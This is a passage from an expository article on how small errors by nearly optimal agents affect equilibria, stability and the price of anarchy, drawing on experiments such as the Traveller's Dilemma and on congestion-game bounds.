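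Conitzer and Oesterheld expect typical learning algorithms to end up at the bad equilibrium if the algorithms consider only their own payoffs. This includes Q-learning (a standard method of learning the value of each action by trial and error) with random exploration. Ramírez and colleagues' results suggest that the outcome may depend on how much the learners explore and whether they ever stop exploring, though the population models they studied don't represent Q-learning.

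### What people do

Capra, Holt and colleagues published an experiment in 1999 in which people played the game for money. Holt's *Markets, Games, and Strategic Behavior* describes sessions of about 10 to 12 people, paired at random in each of ten rounds. Claims ranged from 80 cents to $2.00. The bonus and penalty took one of six values, from 5 to 80 cents, and the equilibrium claim was 80 cents at every value.

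| Bonus and penalty | Average claims |
|---|---|
| 5 or 10 cents | Began about a dollar above the equilibrium and rose slightly |
| 20 or 25 cents | Mostly stayed between $1.00 and $1.50 |
| 50 cents | Began above $1.20 and approached 80 cents in the final rounds |
| 80 cents | Began at about $1.20 and were close to 80 cents in the last four rounds |

The exact theory predicts no difference between these rows. Holt's explanation is that people choose better options more often than worse ones, and make a mistake less often when it costs them more. Claiming more than a partner, rather than matching the partner's claim, costs a player 5 cents in one version and 80 in another. Mistakes also change the other players' best choices, because a high claim is less risky when others make high claims too.

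Holt saw the same pattern in a class of 20 students playing in pairs. With a bonus of 10 cents, the average claim was 137 cents in the first round and 146 in the tenth. When the bonus then rose to 50 cents, claims fell to 80 cents within several rounds. Players who stay close to the equilibrium when others don't can earn less as a result. An online version of the game matches players with the recorded claims of law students, which averaged around 180 cents. A Nobel laureate in economics who played it kept to claims near 130 cents and earned about 25% less than the student who had faced the same claims.

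These results support part of the reply about flat payoffs, because people respond weakly when they have little to gain by changing. Here, though, a weak response keeps the group in a good state instead of a bad one. Software can also play a game many more than ten times, so weak incentives might still drive programs to the equilibrium eventually.

The experiment also doesn't show that high claims were mistakes. Science News' *Traveler’s Dilemma* lists other explanations economists have proposed, including altruism and good socialisation. *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* reports that 38 of 45 game theorists who played a version of the game claimed between 90 and 100. They presumably knew the equilibrium, and a claim in the nineties is close to a best response against opponents like these. The same paper describes one-shot versions with claims from 180 to 300. About 80% of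 players claimed at least 290 when the bonus was small, and about 80% claimed the equilibrium of 180 when it was large. Players therefore react to the size of the bonus even when they can't learn from earlier rounds.

### Long cooperation with a known end

Small regrets can also sustain cooperation when agents meet repeatedly. Suppose two agents play the earlier prisoner's dilemma 200 times (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, 5 for a lone defector). Exact optimisers defect in the last round because there is no future cooperation to protect. That leaves them no reason to cooperate in the round before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they always defect and get 1 per round.

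The economist Roy Radner showed in 1980 that cooperation can last much longer if agents settle for slightly less than the best possible payoff. Suppose each agent cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for the rest of the game. An agent gains most from breaking this rule by defecting only in the last round, which earns it 2 more. Defecting earlier also gains 2 at once, but loses 2 in every later round. Over 200 rounds, the largest gain averages 0.01 per round, so following the rule is an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.01 in average payoff, and each agent gets 3 per round instead of 1. For any positive ε, the rule is an ε-equilibrium in every game that lasts at least 2/ε rounds.

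An agent could get 5 instead of 3 by defecting in the last round, but this gain looks small when averaged over the whole game. A stricter test averages the gain over only the rounds that remain. With ε = 0.01, the agents then have to stop cooperating when 199 rounds are left. In a game of 1,000 rounds, they can still cooperate for the first 801 and average about 2.6 each per round.

Radner studied oligopolies, which are markets with few sellers. The firms cooperate by restricting output to keep prices high, so small regrets benefit the firms at their customers' expense.

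### Which way errors push

The effect of errors on welfare depends on how good the exact equilibrium is. In the game with actions A, B and C, the outcome is the best possible when both agents play A, so errors can only do harm. In the Traveller's Dilemma, the bonus and the penalty cancel, so the pair's total is always twice the lower claim. The equilibrium total of 4 is the lowest possible, and no error can reduce it. Mutual defection likewise gives the lowest total in the prisoner's dilemma.

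Sourbut and colleagues' theorem doesn't show when errors improve the outcome, because it considers only the worst ε-equilibrium. For the Traveller's Dilemma, its term for imperfect responses, W(0) − W(ε), is zero, and the whole shortfall of 98 per traveller counts as ordinary inefficiency. Yet replacing agents that make small errors with exact optimisers could lower each traveller's payoff from 100 to 2. In the game with actions A, B and C, the same replacement could raise payoffs from 0.00099 to 1. In games whose equilibrium is neither the best outcome nor the worst, errors can improve or worsen the result, as they did for the network programs.

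## Approximation-stable games

In the game with actions A, B and C, both agents playing B was an ε-equilibrium that had nothing in common with the exact one. In *On Nash-Equilibria of Approximation-Stable Games*, Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues (2010) studied games in which this can't happen. They call a game (ε, Δ)-approximation-stable if it has an exact equilibrium such that every ε-equilibrium lies within distance Δ of it. The errors are additive regrets, and the games have two agents with payoffs between 0 and 1.

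Distance means variation distance, the amount of probability that has to move to turn one mixed strategy into another. If the strategies give action i the probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ, the distance is ½ Σ|pᵢ − qᵢ|. An agent that plays A 90% of the time and B 10% is at distance 0.1 from one that always plays A. Awasthi and colleagues define the distance between two strategy pairs as the larger of the two agents' distances.

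Every game is (ε, 1)-stable because no distance exceeds 1, so the condition only rules out games when Δ is below 1. In the game with A, B and C, both playing B is at distance 1 from both playing A, so when ε is at least 0.00001, the game is not (ε, Δ)-stable for any Δ below 1.

### Three stable games

In the simplest example, each agent gets 1 for its first action and 0 for its second, whatever the other does. An agent that plays the second action with probability Δ has a regret of exactly Δ, so the game is (ε, ε)-stable for every ε.

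In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins 1 if the coins match, and the other wins 1 if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal probabilities. Suppose the player who wants a match shows heads with probability ½ + Δ. The other player could win with that probability by always showing tails, so if it plays 50:50, it wins Δ less on average than it could. It can reduce this regret by showing tails with probability ½ + Δ′, but then the first player starts to regret not showing tails. The regrets are Δ′(1 + 2Δ) for the first player and Δ(1 − 2Δ′) for the second. The larger regret is smallest when the two are equal, at Δ(1 + 2Δ)/(1 + 4Δ), which is nearly Δ for small errors. If neither player's regret exceeds 0.01, neither player's probability of showing heads can be more than 0.0102 from ½.

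For rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss, Awasthi and colleagues give Δ = 4ε for ε up to 1/6. This holds because the two players' payoffs always add up to 1, so their regrets add up to whatever their two best responses would earn, minus 1. A best response earns at least ½ against any strategy. Each action earns ½ plus half the difference between the probability of the action it beats and the probability of the action that beats it. Against a strategy at distance Δ from equal thirds, the largest of these three differences is at least Δ, so a best response earns at least ½ + Δ/2. The regrets therefore total at least Δ/2, and one of them must be at least Δ/4.

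The statement would be trivially true for ε above 1/6, since no strategy is more than 2/3 away from equal thirds. For very small errors, the true factor is about 2 rather than 4.

### How ε and Δ are related

In every two-agent game with payoffs between 0 and 1, any pair of strategies within α of an exact equilibrium is a 3α-equilibrium. At the exact equilibrium, a given agent gains nothing by switching. If each agent's strategy then moves by at most α, each move changes an expected payoff by at most α. The other agent's move can raise the payoff the given agent would get by switching, and lower the payoff it gets now, by up to α each. The given agent's own move can lower its current payoff by up to another α, so it can now gain at most 3α by switching.

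Strategies close to an equilibrium always have small regrets. A game is approximation-stable if the converse also holds, meaning that strategies with small regrets are always close to an equilibrium. Many games lack this property.

The second fact is that Δ can't be below ε if at least one agent has an action it never uses in the equilibrium. Suppose that agent plays the unused action with probability ε and otherwise follows its equilibrium strategy, which puts it at distance ε from equilibrium. With probability 1 − ε both agents still play best responses to each other, and otherwise neither can miss out on more than 1. Each agent's regret is therefore at most ε, so this is an ε-equilibrium. When agents use all their actions, as in matching pennies, Δ can be smaller than ε, but only when ε is large.

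### The most that two agents can lose

If both agents' strategies are within Δ of an exact equilibrium, their welfare must also be near that equilibrium's welfare. Switching one agent from its equilibrium strategy to its actual one moves at most Δ of probability, so it changes each agent's expected payoff by at most Δ times the range of that agent's payoffs. After both agents have switched, each has lost at most 2Δ times the range of its payoffs.

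This limits amplification. If a game has Δ = 4ε for every small ε, and payoffs range from 0 to 1, no agent can lose more than eight times the larger of the two regrets. The guarantee is weaker if Δ shrinks more slowly than ε. Awasthi and colleagues construct games that are stable with ε = Δ²/32, so Δ is about 5.7√ε. Under the 2Δ bound, losses in these games can grow with the square root of regret, the same disproportion that a flat optimum produces.

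The guarantee limits only the loss relative to the nearby exact equilibrium, not that equilibrium's ordinary inefficiency.

### Larger groups

With n agents, the same replacement argument takes n steps, and the bound becomes nΔ times the payoff range. The actual effect on an agent's payoff can also grow with n if that payoff depends on everyone's action. For example, if 100 agents each independently depart from their usual action 1% of the time, all 100 keep to it only 37% of the time.

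Sourbut and colleagues give a different constant, stating without proof that the average loss in a stable game with n agents is at most 2Δ times the average payoff range, a bound that does not grow with n. This bound holds for two agents but can fail for more. Suppose each agent gets ½ for playing A, plus another ½ if all the others play A. Playing A always earns an agent ½ more than playing anything else, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to play A, which gives each agent 1. An agent that plays something else with probability Δ has a regret of Δ/2, so every ε-equilibrium lies within 2ε of this equilibrium. The table shows the result when every agent departs from A with probability 0.01, which gives each a regret of 0.005.

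| Agents | Loss per agent | 2Δ | nΔ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.048 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.320 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

With ten agents, the loss is more than twice the printed bound. The bound would hold for any number of agents if Δ measured the distance between the probabilities of whole outcomes, but the definition Sourbut and colleagues cite measures it separately for each agent's strategy. This error doesn't affect their main theorem, which keeps the term W(0) − W(ε) as it is.

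The example also shows amplification in a well-behaved game, with a single equilibrium, a dominant action for every agent, and a Δ of only 2ε. The loss per agent is still about 10 times the regret with ten agents and 64 times with a hundred. To guarantee that 100 agents lose no more than a tenth of the payoff range, a designer would need a Δ of at most 0.001.

### When the payoffs are slightly wrong

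Approximation stability limits regret, whatever its source. *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games* (Balcan and Braverman, 2018) starts from errors in the payoffs instead. Two companies choosing actions in a new market, for example, can only estimate the future price of oil or demand for electricity. A game is (ε, Δ)-perturbation-stable if, whenever each payoff changes by at most ε, every equilibrium of the changed game is within Δ of some equilibrium of the original.

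This condition concerns perception errors, but it treats them as additive rather than multiplicative. If each agent misjudges its own payoffs by at most ε and plays a best response to what it believes, the agents are at an exact equilibrium of a slightly changed game. The condition covers only agents whose play has settled, not agents whose misjudgements keep shifting as they respond to one another.

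Balcan and Braverman proved that (ε, Δ)-perturbation stability is equivalent to approximation stability for *well-supported* 2ε-equilibria, in which every action an agent uses is within 2ε of its best. An agent that misjudges each payoff by at most ε may overrate one action and underrate another, so it may choose an action that is up to 2ε worse than the best. Conversely, changing payoffs by at most ε can make any well-supported 2ε-equilibrium exact, by making the actions each agent uses equally good and its unused actions no better.

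A game can therefore be stable against perception errors but unstable against other kinds of error. In a version of their example, each agent gets 1 for playing A and 0.98 for playing B, whatever the other agent does. Misjudging payoffs by up to 0.005 can't reverse a gap of 0.02, so both agents always play A and Δ is 0. But an agent that plays B half the time has an average regret of 0.01, so the game is not (0.01, Δ)-approximation-stable for any Δ below ½.

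The difference matters if B harms someone else. Suppose an agent's choice of B also lowers the other agent's payoff by 0.5, which changes neither agent's incentives. Agents that misjudge payoffs slightly still lose nothing, but two agents that play B half the time lose 0.26 each, even though each has a regret of only 0.01. To judge whether this game is safe, one has to know whether the agents' regret comes from faulty estimates or from occasional slips.

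Perturbation stability also allows a game to have several equilibria far apart. In another of Balcan and Braverman's examples, two people each choose between staying home, which is worth ½, and going to one of several meeting places, which is worth 1 if the other person is there and 0 otherwise. For ε below 1/6, every well-supported ε-equilibrium is within 2ε of an exact equilibrium. But both staying home and both going to the same meeting place are equilibria, so being near an equilibrium doesn't determine whether they get ½ or 1.

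### Predictable is not the same as good

The prisoner's dilemma is approximation-stable. Dividing its payoffs by 5 puts them between 0 and 1, and an agent then gains at least 0.2 by defecting, whatever the other does. An agent that cooperates with probability x has a regret of at least 0.2x, so Δ is 5ε. With ε = 0.01, both agents defect at least 95% of the time and predictably do badly. The equilibrium is inefficient, and stability makes it harder for the agents to escape it by accident.

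The Traveller's Dilemma is as unstable as a game can be, since the ε-equilibrium where both travellers claim 100 is at distance 1, the maximum possible, from the exact equilibrium. Here the instability allows a better outcome, because both travellers receive more at this ε-equilibrium than at the exact one.

A large Δ also doesn't always mean a large change in the outcome, because variation distance treats all actions as equally different. Balcan and Braverman describe a public goods game in which two players each contribute a whole number of dollars, and both get back 75 cents for every dollar that either puts in. Each dollar costs its giver a net 25 cents, so neither player contributes in equilibrium, although both would gain if they contributed equally. Errors of less than 12.5 cents in the payoffs don't change the equilibrium. An error of slightly more than 25 cents in a single payoff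 can make a contribution of one dollar a best response. The new equilibrium is then at distance 1 from the old one, the maximum, even though the only change is that one player gives a dollar, which leaves the pair 50 cents better off.

For the same reason, the welfare bound is of little use when agents set quantities. If each of the 100 network programs sends 1.1 units instead of 1, they are at distance 1 from equilibrium. The bound then allows a loss as large as the whole range of payoffs, but each program actually loses 1.00.

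### Finding the equilibrium

Stability was meant to help predict how agents will play, which requires finding at least an approximate equilibrium. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta had shown that every two-agent game with n actions per agent has an ε-equilibrium in which each agent uses only about log n/ε² actions. A computer can find one by trying all sets of actions of that size, which takes roughly n^(log n/ε²) steps. Awasthi and colleagues proved that in a stable game, about (Δ/ε)² log(1 + 1/Δ) log n actions per agent are enough.

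The proof shows that stability forces the equilibrium to concentrate on few actions. If an agent spread its probability thinly over many actions, one could split them into two groups that look almost the same to the opponent. Moving a probability of Δ from one group to the other would then let the opponent gain less than ε by reacting, so the result would be an ε-equilibrium at distance Δ from the original. A slightly larger shift would break the stability condition.

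For ε = 0.01 and Δ = 0.04, the factor multiplying log n in the exponent falls from 10,000 to about 52, ignoring constants. The running time is much better in theory but still far too long in practice. When Δ is very close to ε (at most 2ε − 6ε²), about 1/ε actions suffice to come within a constant multiple of ε, and the running time is polynomial in n for any fixed ε.

The dependence on log n can't be removed entirely. The games with ε = Δ²/32 have no ε-equilibrium in which the agents use fewer than (1 − Δ) log₂ n actions. Loosely stable games are also no easier to solve than games in general. Balcan and Braverman showed how to embed any game in a larger one that is stable with Δ = 8ε^(1/4), so that an ε-equilibrium of the larger game gives a (8ε)^(1/4)-equilibrium of the original. For example, with ε = 0.0001, a fast method for finding ε-equilibria in games with Δ = 0.8 could be used to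 find a 0.17-equilibrium of any game.

### Checking whether a game is stable

A designer would want to know Δ before relying on it, but finding it can be harder than finding an equilibrium. *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani, 2016) shows that, for any constant ε below 1/8, deciding whether a game has two ε-equilibria that are far apart takes about n^(log n) steps in the worst case. The result assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve. It holds even when the check only has to distinguish games where every ε-equilibrium lies within 1/7 of a single exact one from games where two ε-equilibria are at distance 1.

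Finding how stable a game is becomes easier if the two agents' payoffs always add up to the same number. For these constant-sum games, Balcan and Braverman give an algorithm that takes an error level α and finds a Δ such that the game is (α/2, 2Δ)-stable but not (α, Δ/2)-stable. The running time is polynomial in n for fixed α, but the exponent grows with 1/α² and is already around 100 for α = 0.1.

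Anagnostides and Sandholm (2024), in *Convergence of log(1/ε) for Gradient-Based Algorithms in Zero-Sum Games*, show what makes such games stable. They work with an inequality in which the two agents' regrets together are at least κ times the distance to equilibrium, so a larger κ means a more stable game. They bound κ from below using

- the smallest probability that either agent gives to an action it uses;
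- how much worse the unused actions are;
- how far the payoffs of the actions in use are from being redundant, in the sense that some could be computed from the others.

Anyone who has solved a game can calculate these. κ can be arbitrarily close to zero even when each agent has only three actions. In one example, one agent pays the other 0.001, 0.002 or 1 if both pick the first, second or third action respectively, and nothing otherwise. If the payer always picks the first action and the receiver always picks the third, their regrets total 0.001. But in equilibrium, the receiver would pick the third action less than 0.1% of the time.

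Such cases are fragile, however. Anagnostides and Sandholm proved that if small random noise is added to every payoff, then with high probability the distance to equilibrium is at most ε times a polynomial in the number of actions and 1/σ, where σ is the size of the noise. Since real payoffs are never known exactly, this is some reason to think that extreme instability is rare in zero-sum games. But the polynomial may be large, and a group needs the result least in zero-sum games, because total welfare is constant and each agent's payoff in any ε-equilibrium is within ε of its equilibrium value, however far the strategies are from equilibrium. The result doesn't cover games in which both agents can lose, such as the one with actions A, B and C.

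Often a game's payoffs can only be estimated from a simulator. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) shows that if every estimated payoff is close to the true one, then every exact equilibrium of the true game is an approximate equilibrium of the estimated game, and every approximate equilibrium of the estimated game is an approximate equilibrium of the true one. The same reasoning applies to stability. If each estimate is within η of the true payoff, every ε-equilibrium of the true game is an (ε + 2η)-equilibrium of the estimated game. So if the estimated game is (ε + 2η, Δ)-stable, all the true game's ε-equilibria, including its exact ones, lie in one ball of radius Δ, and the true game is (ε, 2Δ)-stable.

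A direct check requires an estimate for every combination of actions. Two agents with ten actions each have 100 combinations, but ten such agents have 10 billion. This makes the check infeasible for large groups unless the game has some known structure, such as the inequality that defines smooth games.

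## The price of anarchy when agents are only nearly optimal

A smoothness argument bounds collective losses without checking every combination of actions. It needs only one inequality, which researchers can often prove for a whole class of games at once, whatever the number of agents. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, generalized the method and showed that its guarantees extend to agents that are only nearly optimal.

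### The inequality and the proof

Let Cᵢ(s) be agent i's cost in outcome s, let C(s) be the sum of all the agents' costs, and let o be the outcome with the lowest total. If agent i alone switches to its part in o while the others carry on as in s, its cost becomes Cᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ). The game is smooth, with constants λ > 0 and μ < 1, if every outcome s satisfies

Σ Cᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(o) + μC(s).

The constant μ limits how far a bad outcome can spoil the option of switching to one's part in the best outcome.

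At an exact equilibrium, no agent can lower its cost by switching to its part in o. The total cost C(s) is therefore at most the left side of the inequality, which is at most λC(o) + μC(s). Subtracting μC(s) from both sides and dividing by 1 − μ gives C(s) ≤ λC(o)/(1 − μ), so the price of anarchy is at most λ/(1 − μ).

The standard application is to congestion games, in which agents choose among shared resources such as roads or servers, and the cost of using a resource depends on how many agents use it. In a linear congestion game, that cost is ax + b for x users, with a and b both at least 0. Suppose y agents use a resource in o and z agents use it in s. If one agent switches to it from s, the resource then has at most z + 1 users. For all whole numbers, y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z², and summing over the resources proves smoothness with λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3. The price of anarchy in these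 games is therefore at most 2.5. The example with two drivers and two roads is a linear congestion game, and its ratio of 4/3 is well below 2.5.

### Adding the agents' errors

The proof uses the equilibrium assumption only once, so it is easy to weaken. Let each agent's cost be at most 1 + ε times what any other action would cost it, which is the multiplicative measure of regret. The same steps give C(s) ≤ (1 + ε)[λC(o) + μC(s)], and therefore

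C(s)/C(o) ≤ (1 + ε)λ / (1 − μ(1 + ε)).

The error appears twice in the bound because each agent's cost can be 1 + ε times what it would be after switching, and the other agents' extra costs can also make switching less attractive. Near ε = 0, each 1% of error raises the bound by about 1/(1 − μ) per cent, or 1.5% in linear congestion games. The bound fails once μ(1 + ε) reaches 1. With μ = 1/3, this happens at ε = 2, when an agent's cost may be three times what it would be after switching. Christodoulou and colleagues showed how to choose other values of λ and μ that still give a bound for errors this large.

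The table shows the results for linear costs and smaller errors. In an atomic game, each agent is large enough to affect congestion by itself. In a non-atomic game, each agent is a negligible part of a crowd, like one car in a city's traffic. The constants for non-atomic games are λ = 1 and μ = 1/4.

| Each agent's ε | Atomic: 5(1+ε)/(2−ε) | Non-atomic: 4(1+ε)/(3−ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 1.33 |
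| 0.1 | 2.89 | 1.52 |
| 0.3 | 3.82 | 1.93 |

Roughgarden's paper has 5 − 5ε as the first numerator, but the algebra gives 5 + 5ε. The top row shows the ordinary inefficiency, without any agent errors. Errors of 10% add about 0.39 to the atomic bound and 0.18 to the non-atomic one.

The same formula covers perception errors once agents have stopped changing their actions. An agent that misjudges costs by a factor of up to 1.05 in either direction may choose an action that costs up to 1.05² = 1.1025 times as much as the best one, so its ε is at most 10.25%. Misjudgements that keep changing while agents respond to one another can do more damage.

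For action errors, an additive version is more convenient:

C(s) ≤ λC(o)/(1 − μ) + (sum of all agents' regrets)/(1 − μ).

In a linear congestion game, each minute of regret adds at most 1.5 minutes to the upper bound on total travel time. If a driver loses an average of 2 minutes a day to rare wrong turns, those turns add at most 3 minutes a day to the bound.

The formula limits how far the cost can exceed λC(o)/(1 − μ), which can be far above the cost of the exact equilibrium. It is therefore consistent with the example of the 100 network programs, whose loss was 100 times their regret. Each program's cost is 1 at the optimum, 9.9 at the equilibrium and 10.9 when all of them send 10% too much. The best guarantee that any choice of λ and μ gives for this game is 20.8 times the optimum. A cost of 10.9 is still below that limit, so the guarantee holds but does not show that the loss was amplified.

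### Errors that help

The best ε-equilibrium can improve but not worsen as ε grows. Christodoulou and colleagues measured this with the price of stability, which is the same ratio as the price of anarchy but uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst.

Suppose many drivers choose between a road that always takes an hour and a road that takes x hours when a fraction x of them use it. In the exact equilibrium, everyone takes the second road, and every trip lasts 60 minutes. If drivers accept routes up to 10% slower than the fastest, about 9% of them can take the first road, which reduces the average trip to 55 minutes. If they accept routes that take up to twice as long as the fastest (ε = 1), half can use each road, which reduces the average to 45 minutes, the lowest possible.

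Small tolerances can reduce travel time more when drivers face several such choices in a row. Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, describe ten of these road pairs placed end to end. The exact equilibrium takes 10 hours. If each driver takes the fixed-time road in just one of the ten stages, and a tenth of the drivers do so in each stage, every trip takes 9.1 hours, while the fastest available route would take 9.0. Drivers who accept a route about 1% slower than the fastest therefore get home 9% sooner than at the exact equilibrium. Someone has to spread the drivers evenly over the stages, which is why Cheng and Jiang have navigation apps in mind.

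### A perfect equilibrium beside a bad near-equilibrium

Price-of-anarchy bounds compare outcomes with the optimum, so they don't show amplification, which is how much worse an ε-equilibrium is than an exact one. A slight change to an example from Christodoulou and Koutsoupias shows that this difference can be large even in linear congestion games. They used the original example to prove that the price of anarchy can be 2.5.

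Three programs share six servers, and each server delays every program on it by one second per user. Each program can follow a short plan that uses two servers or a long plan that uses three. The short plans don't overlap, so if all three programs use them, each waits 2 seconds. If all three use the long plans, three servers have two users each and three have one, and each program waits 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 seconds. A program that switches alone to its short plan joins two others on one server and one other on the second, so it still waits 3 + 2 = 5 seconds. The long plans are therefore an exact equilibrium in which each program waits 2.5 times as long as at the optimum, and none of the extra delay comes from programs being only nearly optimal.

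Suppose the long plan also takes 0.05 seconds to set up. The short plan is then the better choice whatever the others do, so the only equilibrium is the optimum, with a total of 6 seconds. But if everyone still uses the long plans, each program waits 5.05 seconds when it could wait 5 by switching to the short plan. This is an ε-equilibrium with ε = 1%, and its total of 15.15 seconds is about 2.5 times that of the only exact equilibrium. The programs' regrets add up to 0.15 seconds, while the total is 9.15 seconds longer than the optimum, an amplification of 61. Shortening the set-up time can make ε arbitrarily small while barely changing the loss.

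So in this class of games too, no error is small enough to be safe in every game. But small errors can raise the total cost to about 2.5 times the optimum and not much further, whereas in Sourbut and colleagues' construction they could destroy almost all the welfare.

The modified game also satisfies the smoothness inequality with λ = 1/61 and μ = 60/61, and these constants show the amplification. They correctly give a price of anarchy of 1 when agents optimize exactly, but the bound rises steeply as the agents' errors grow.

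| Each agent's ε | Bound with μ = 1/3 | Bound with μ = 60/61 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5% | 2.52 | 1.44 |
| 1% | 2.54 | 2.53 |
| 1.5% | 2.56 | 10.15 |

Both columns are valid, so the reader can use the smaller number in each row. With μ = 60/61, the factor 1/(1 − μ) is 61, which is exactly the amplification in the example. A designer who can prove a low price of anarchy only with μ close to 1 should therefore not expect the price of anarchy to stay low when agents make small errors.

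### Crowds

Small errors are less dangerous in large crowds of small agents. In these non-atomic games, all exact equilibria have the same total cost, so there is a single baseline, and Cheng and Jiang worked out how far an ε-equilibrium can be from it. With linear costs and ε up to 1/3, its total cost is at most 1/(1 − √(ε/(1+ε))) times that of the exact equilibrium. For ε = 1%, that is an increase of at most about 11%. The possible increase shrinks to zero as ε does, unlike in the example of the programs and their servers. Price-of-anarchy bounds can't establish this, because even at ε = 0 they allow a difference of a third.

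One of their constructions, with small numbers put in, shows how the increase arises. A ring has 21 roads, and each takes one minute to drive per unit of traffic on it. There are 21 groups of drivers, each adding one unit of traffic. A group can drive along its own stretch of 11 ring roads, or use the other 10 and a private road that always takes 10 minutes. If every group uses its private road, each ring road carries 10 units and both routes take 110 minutes, so this is an exact equilibrium. If every group takes its 11-road stretch, each ring road carries 11 units and the trip takes 121 minutes, while the other route would take 120. Each driver could save only 1 minute by switching, less than 1% of the trip, but everyone travels for 11 minutes longer than in the exact equilibrium.

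The square root in the bound comes from comparing the two kinds of equilibrium. Let x be the traffic on a road in the exact equilibrium and x′ the traffic in the ε-equilibrium. In the exact equilibrium, drivers can't gain on average by switching to the ε-equilibrium's routes, and in the ε-equilibrium, they can gain only a little by switching to the exact equilibrium's routes. For linear roads, these two facts imply that the sum of a(x′ − x)² over all roads is at most ε times a total travel time. This limits the square of the change in traffic in proportion to ε, so the change itself can be as large as √ε. Cutting the possible loss to a tenth therefore requires cutting ε to about a hundredth, as it did for agents with flat optima.

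The effect of an error also depends on the shape of the network. On networks built only from pieces joined end to end or side by side, an error of 1% can raise the total by at most 1%. Cheng and Jiang found increases of order √ε on networks with cross-links, even when no route has more than three roads. The ordinary price of anarchy doesn't reflect this difference because two parallel roads are enough to produce its worst case.

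### Agents that learn

Learning agents may never reach an equilibrium, but the additive formula applies to any outcome, so one can average it over many rounds. The bound then depends on each agent's average regret, which is how much its average cost per round exceeds what it would have been had the agent repeated the best single action throughout. If this regret falls towards zero for every agent, Roughgarden's theorem implies that the average social cost is at most λ/(1 − μ) times the optimum, plus a remainder that vanishes. Simple learning algorithms achieve such low regret whatever the other agents do.

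Low regret is a weaker requirement than equilibrium, because it compares the agent only with fixed actions. In one of Roughgarden's examples, four agents choose among six servers numbered 0 to 5, and each wants the load on its server, meaning the number of agents using it, to be as low as possible. In a pure-strategy equilibrium they all choose different servers, so each has a load of 1. Suppose instead that in each round they occupy either the three even servers or the three odd ones, with two agents on one server and one on each of the others, and that they cycle through all such arrangements. Each agent then has an average load of 1.5. It would have had the same average on any fixed server, so its average regret is zero, even though it could have had a load of 1 in every round by moving to an adjacent server. Game theorists call this pattern a coarse correlated equilibrium, meaning that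 no agent would gain by switching to a fixed action. Smoothness bounds cover all such equilibria, including approximate ones.

How quickly the guarantee takes effect depends on the learning algorithm. Foster, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Learning in Games*, allowed each learner a small proportional error ε as well as a fixed amount of regret. They proved that the average social cost over T rounds is at most

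λC(o)/(1 − μ − ε) + nA/[Tε(1 − μ − ε)],

where n is the number of agents and A depends on the algorithm. For Hedge, a standard algorithm that shifts probability towards actions that have cost less so far, A is the logarithm of the number of actions. Take 100 agents with ten actions each in a linear congestion game, with costs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For ε = 0.05, the first term is 2.70 times the optimum. After 10,000 rounds, the second is about 0.0075 per agent. Ordinary regret bounds shrink with 1/√T, and accepting the 5% error is what allows the faster rate of 1/T. Foster and colleagues also proved guarantees for populations in which new agents keep replacing old ones, provided the turnover isn't too fast.

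Some rounds can be much worse than the average. If the average cost is 2.5 times the optimum, the group could be at the optimum in 90% of rounds and at 16 times the optimum in the rest. A hospital or power grid might not survive those rounds. Agents can also have low average regret without playing sensibly. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) constructed smooth games in which every agent, in every round, plays an action that is worse than some alternative whatever the others do, yet its average regret falls to zero. They chose the learning algorithms to produce this result, so it shows that such play is possible with low regret, but not that it is typical.

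### Agents with the wrong objective

Roughgarden's argument requires the agents' costs to add up to at least the social cost. Agents with objective errors may violate this, because the cost an agent tries to reduce, Jᵢ, is no longer its principal's cost. Tolls have the same effect by changing what drivers pay without changing how long they travel. Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019), in *When Smoothness is Not Enough*, showed that the original method gives needlessly weak bounds in such cases. They replaced its inequality with

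Σ Jᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − Σ Jᵢ(s) + C(s) ≤ λC(o) + μC(s).

At an equilibrium, the first sum is at least as large as the second, so C(s) is at most the left side and the bound λ/(1 − μ) follows as before. If the agents also have regret, the first sum can be smaller than the second by at most their total regret, and the bound grows by at most that total divided by 1 − μ. The same formula therefore covers both objective errors and imperfect responses, though if J and C differ greatly, there may be no useful values of λ and μ. For a broad class of congestion games, Chandan and colleagues can efficiently compute the exact worst case and the tolls that minimise it.

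*Playing the Wrong Game* (2014) studies a related problem, in which drivers differ in how they misperceive costs. It extends smoothness to these biases and derives bounds for mixed populations of drivers.

*On the Robustness of the Approximate Price of Anarchy* (Bilò, 2018) goes beyond smoothness. It covers games in which an agent's objective can be any weighted sum of everyone's costs, so the agent may care about others or wish them harm. The social cost can be either the sum of individual costs or the largest one. For every ε, the worst ratio of social cost to the optimum over the whole class is the same for approximate coarse correlated equilibria as for approximate equilibria in pure strategies. So the guarantee is no worse for agents that only keep their average regret low than for agents that settle on fixed actions with the same ε.

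### Where the guarantees run out

Some games have good exact equilibria but no smoothness guarantee. In a network formation game, each agent pays for its own links and wants short connections to everyone else, and every agent's cost is infinite if the network is disconnected. If one agent switches to its links in the best network while the others keep their current ones, the result may be disconnected. The left side of the smoothness inequality is then infinite, so no λ and μ can satisfy it. Researchers have proved useful bounds for exact pure-strategy equilibria of these games, but their proofs use the equilibrium assumption in ways that don't automatically extend to agents with small regrets.

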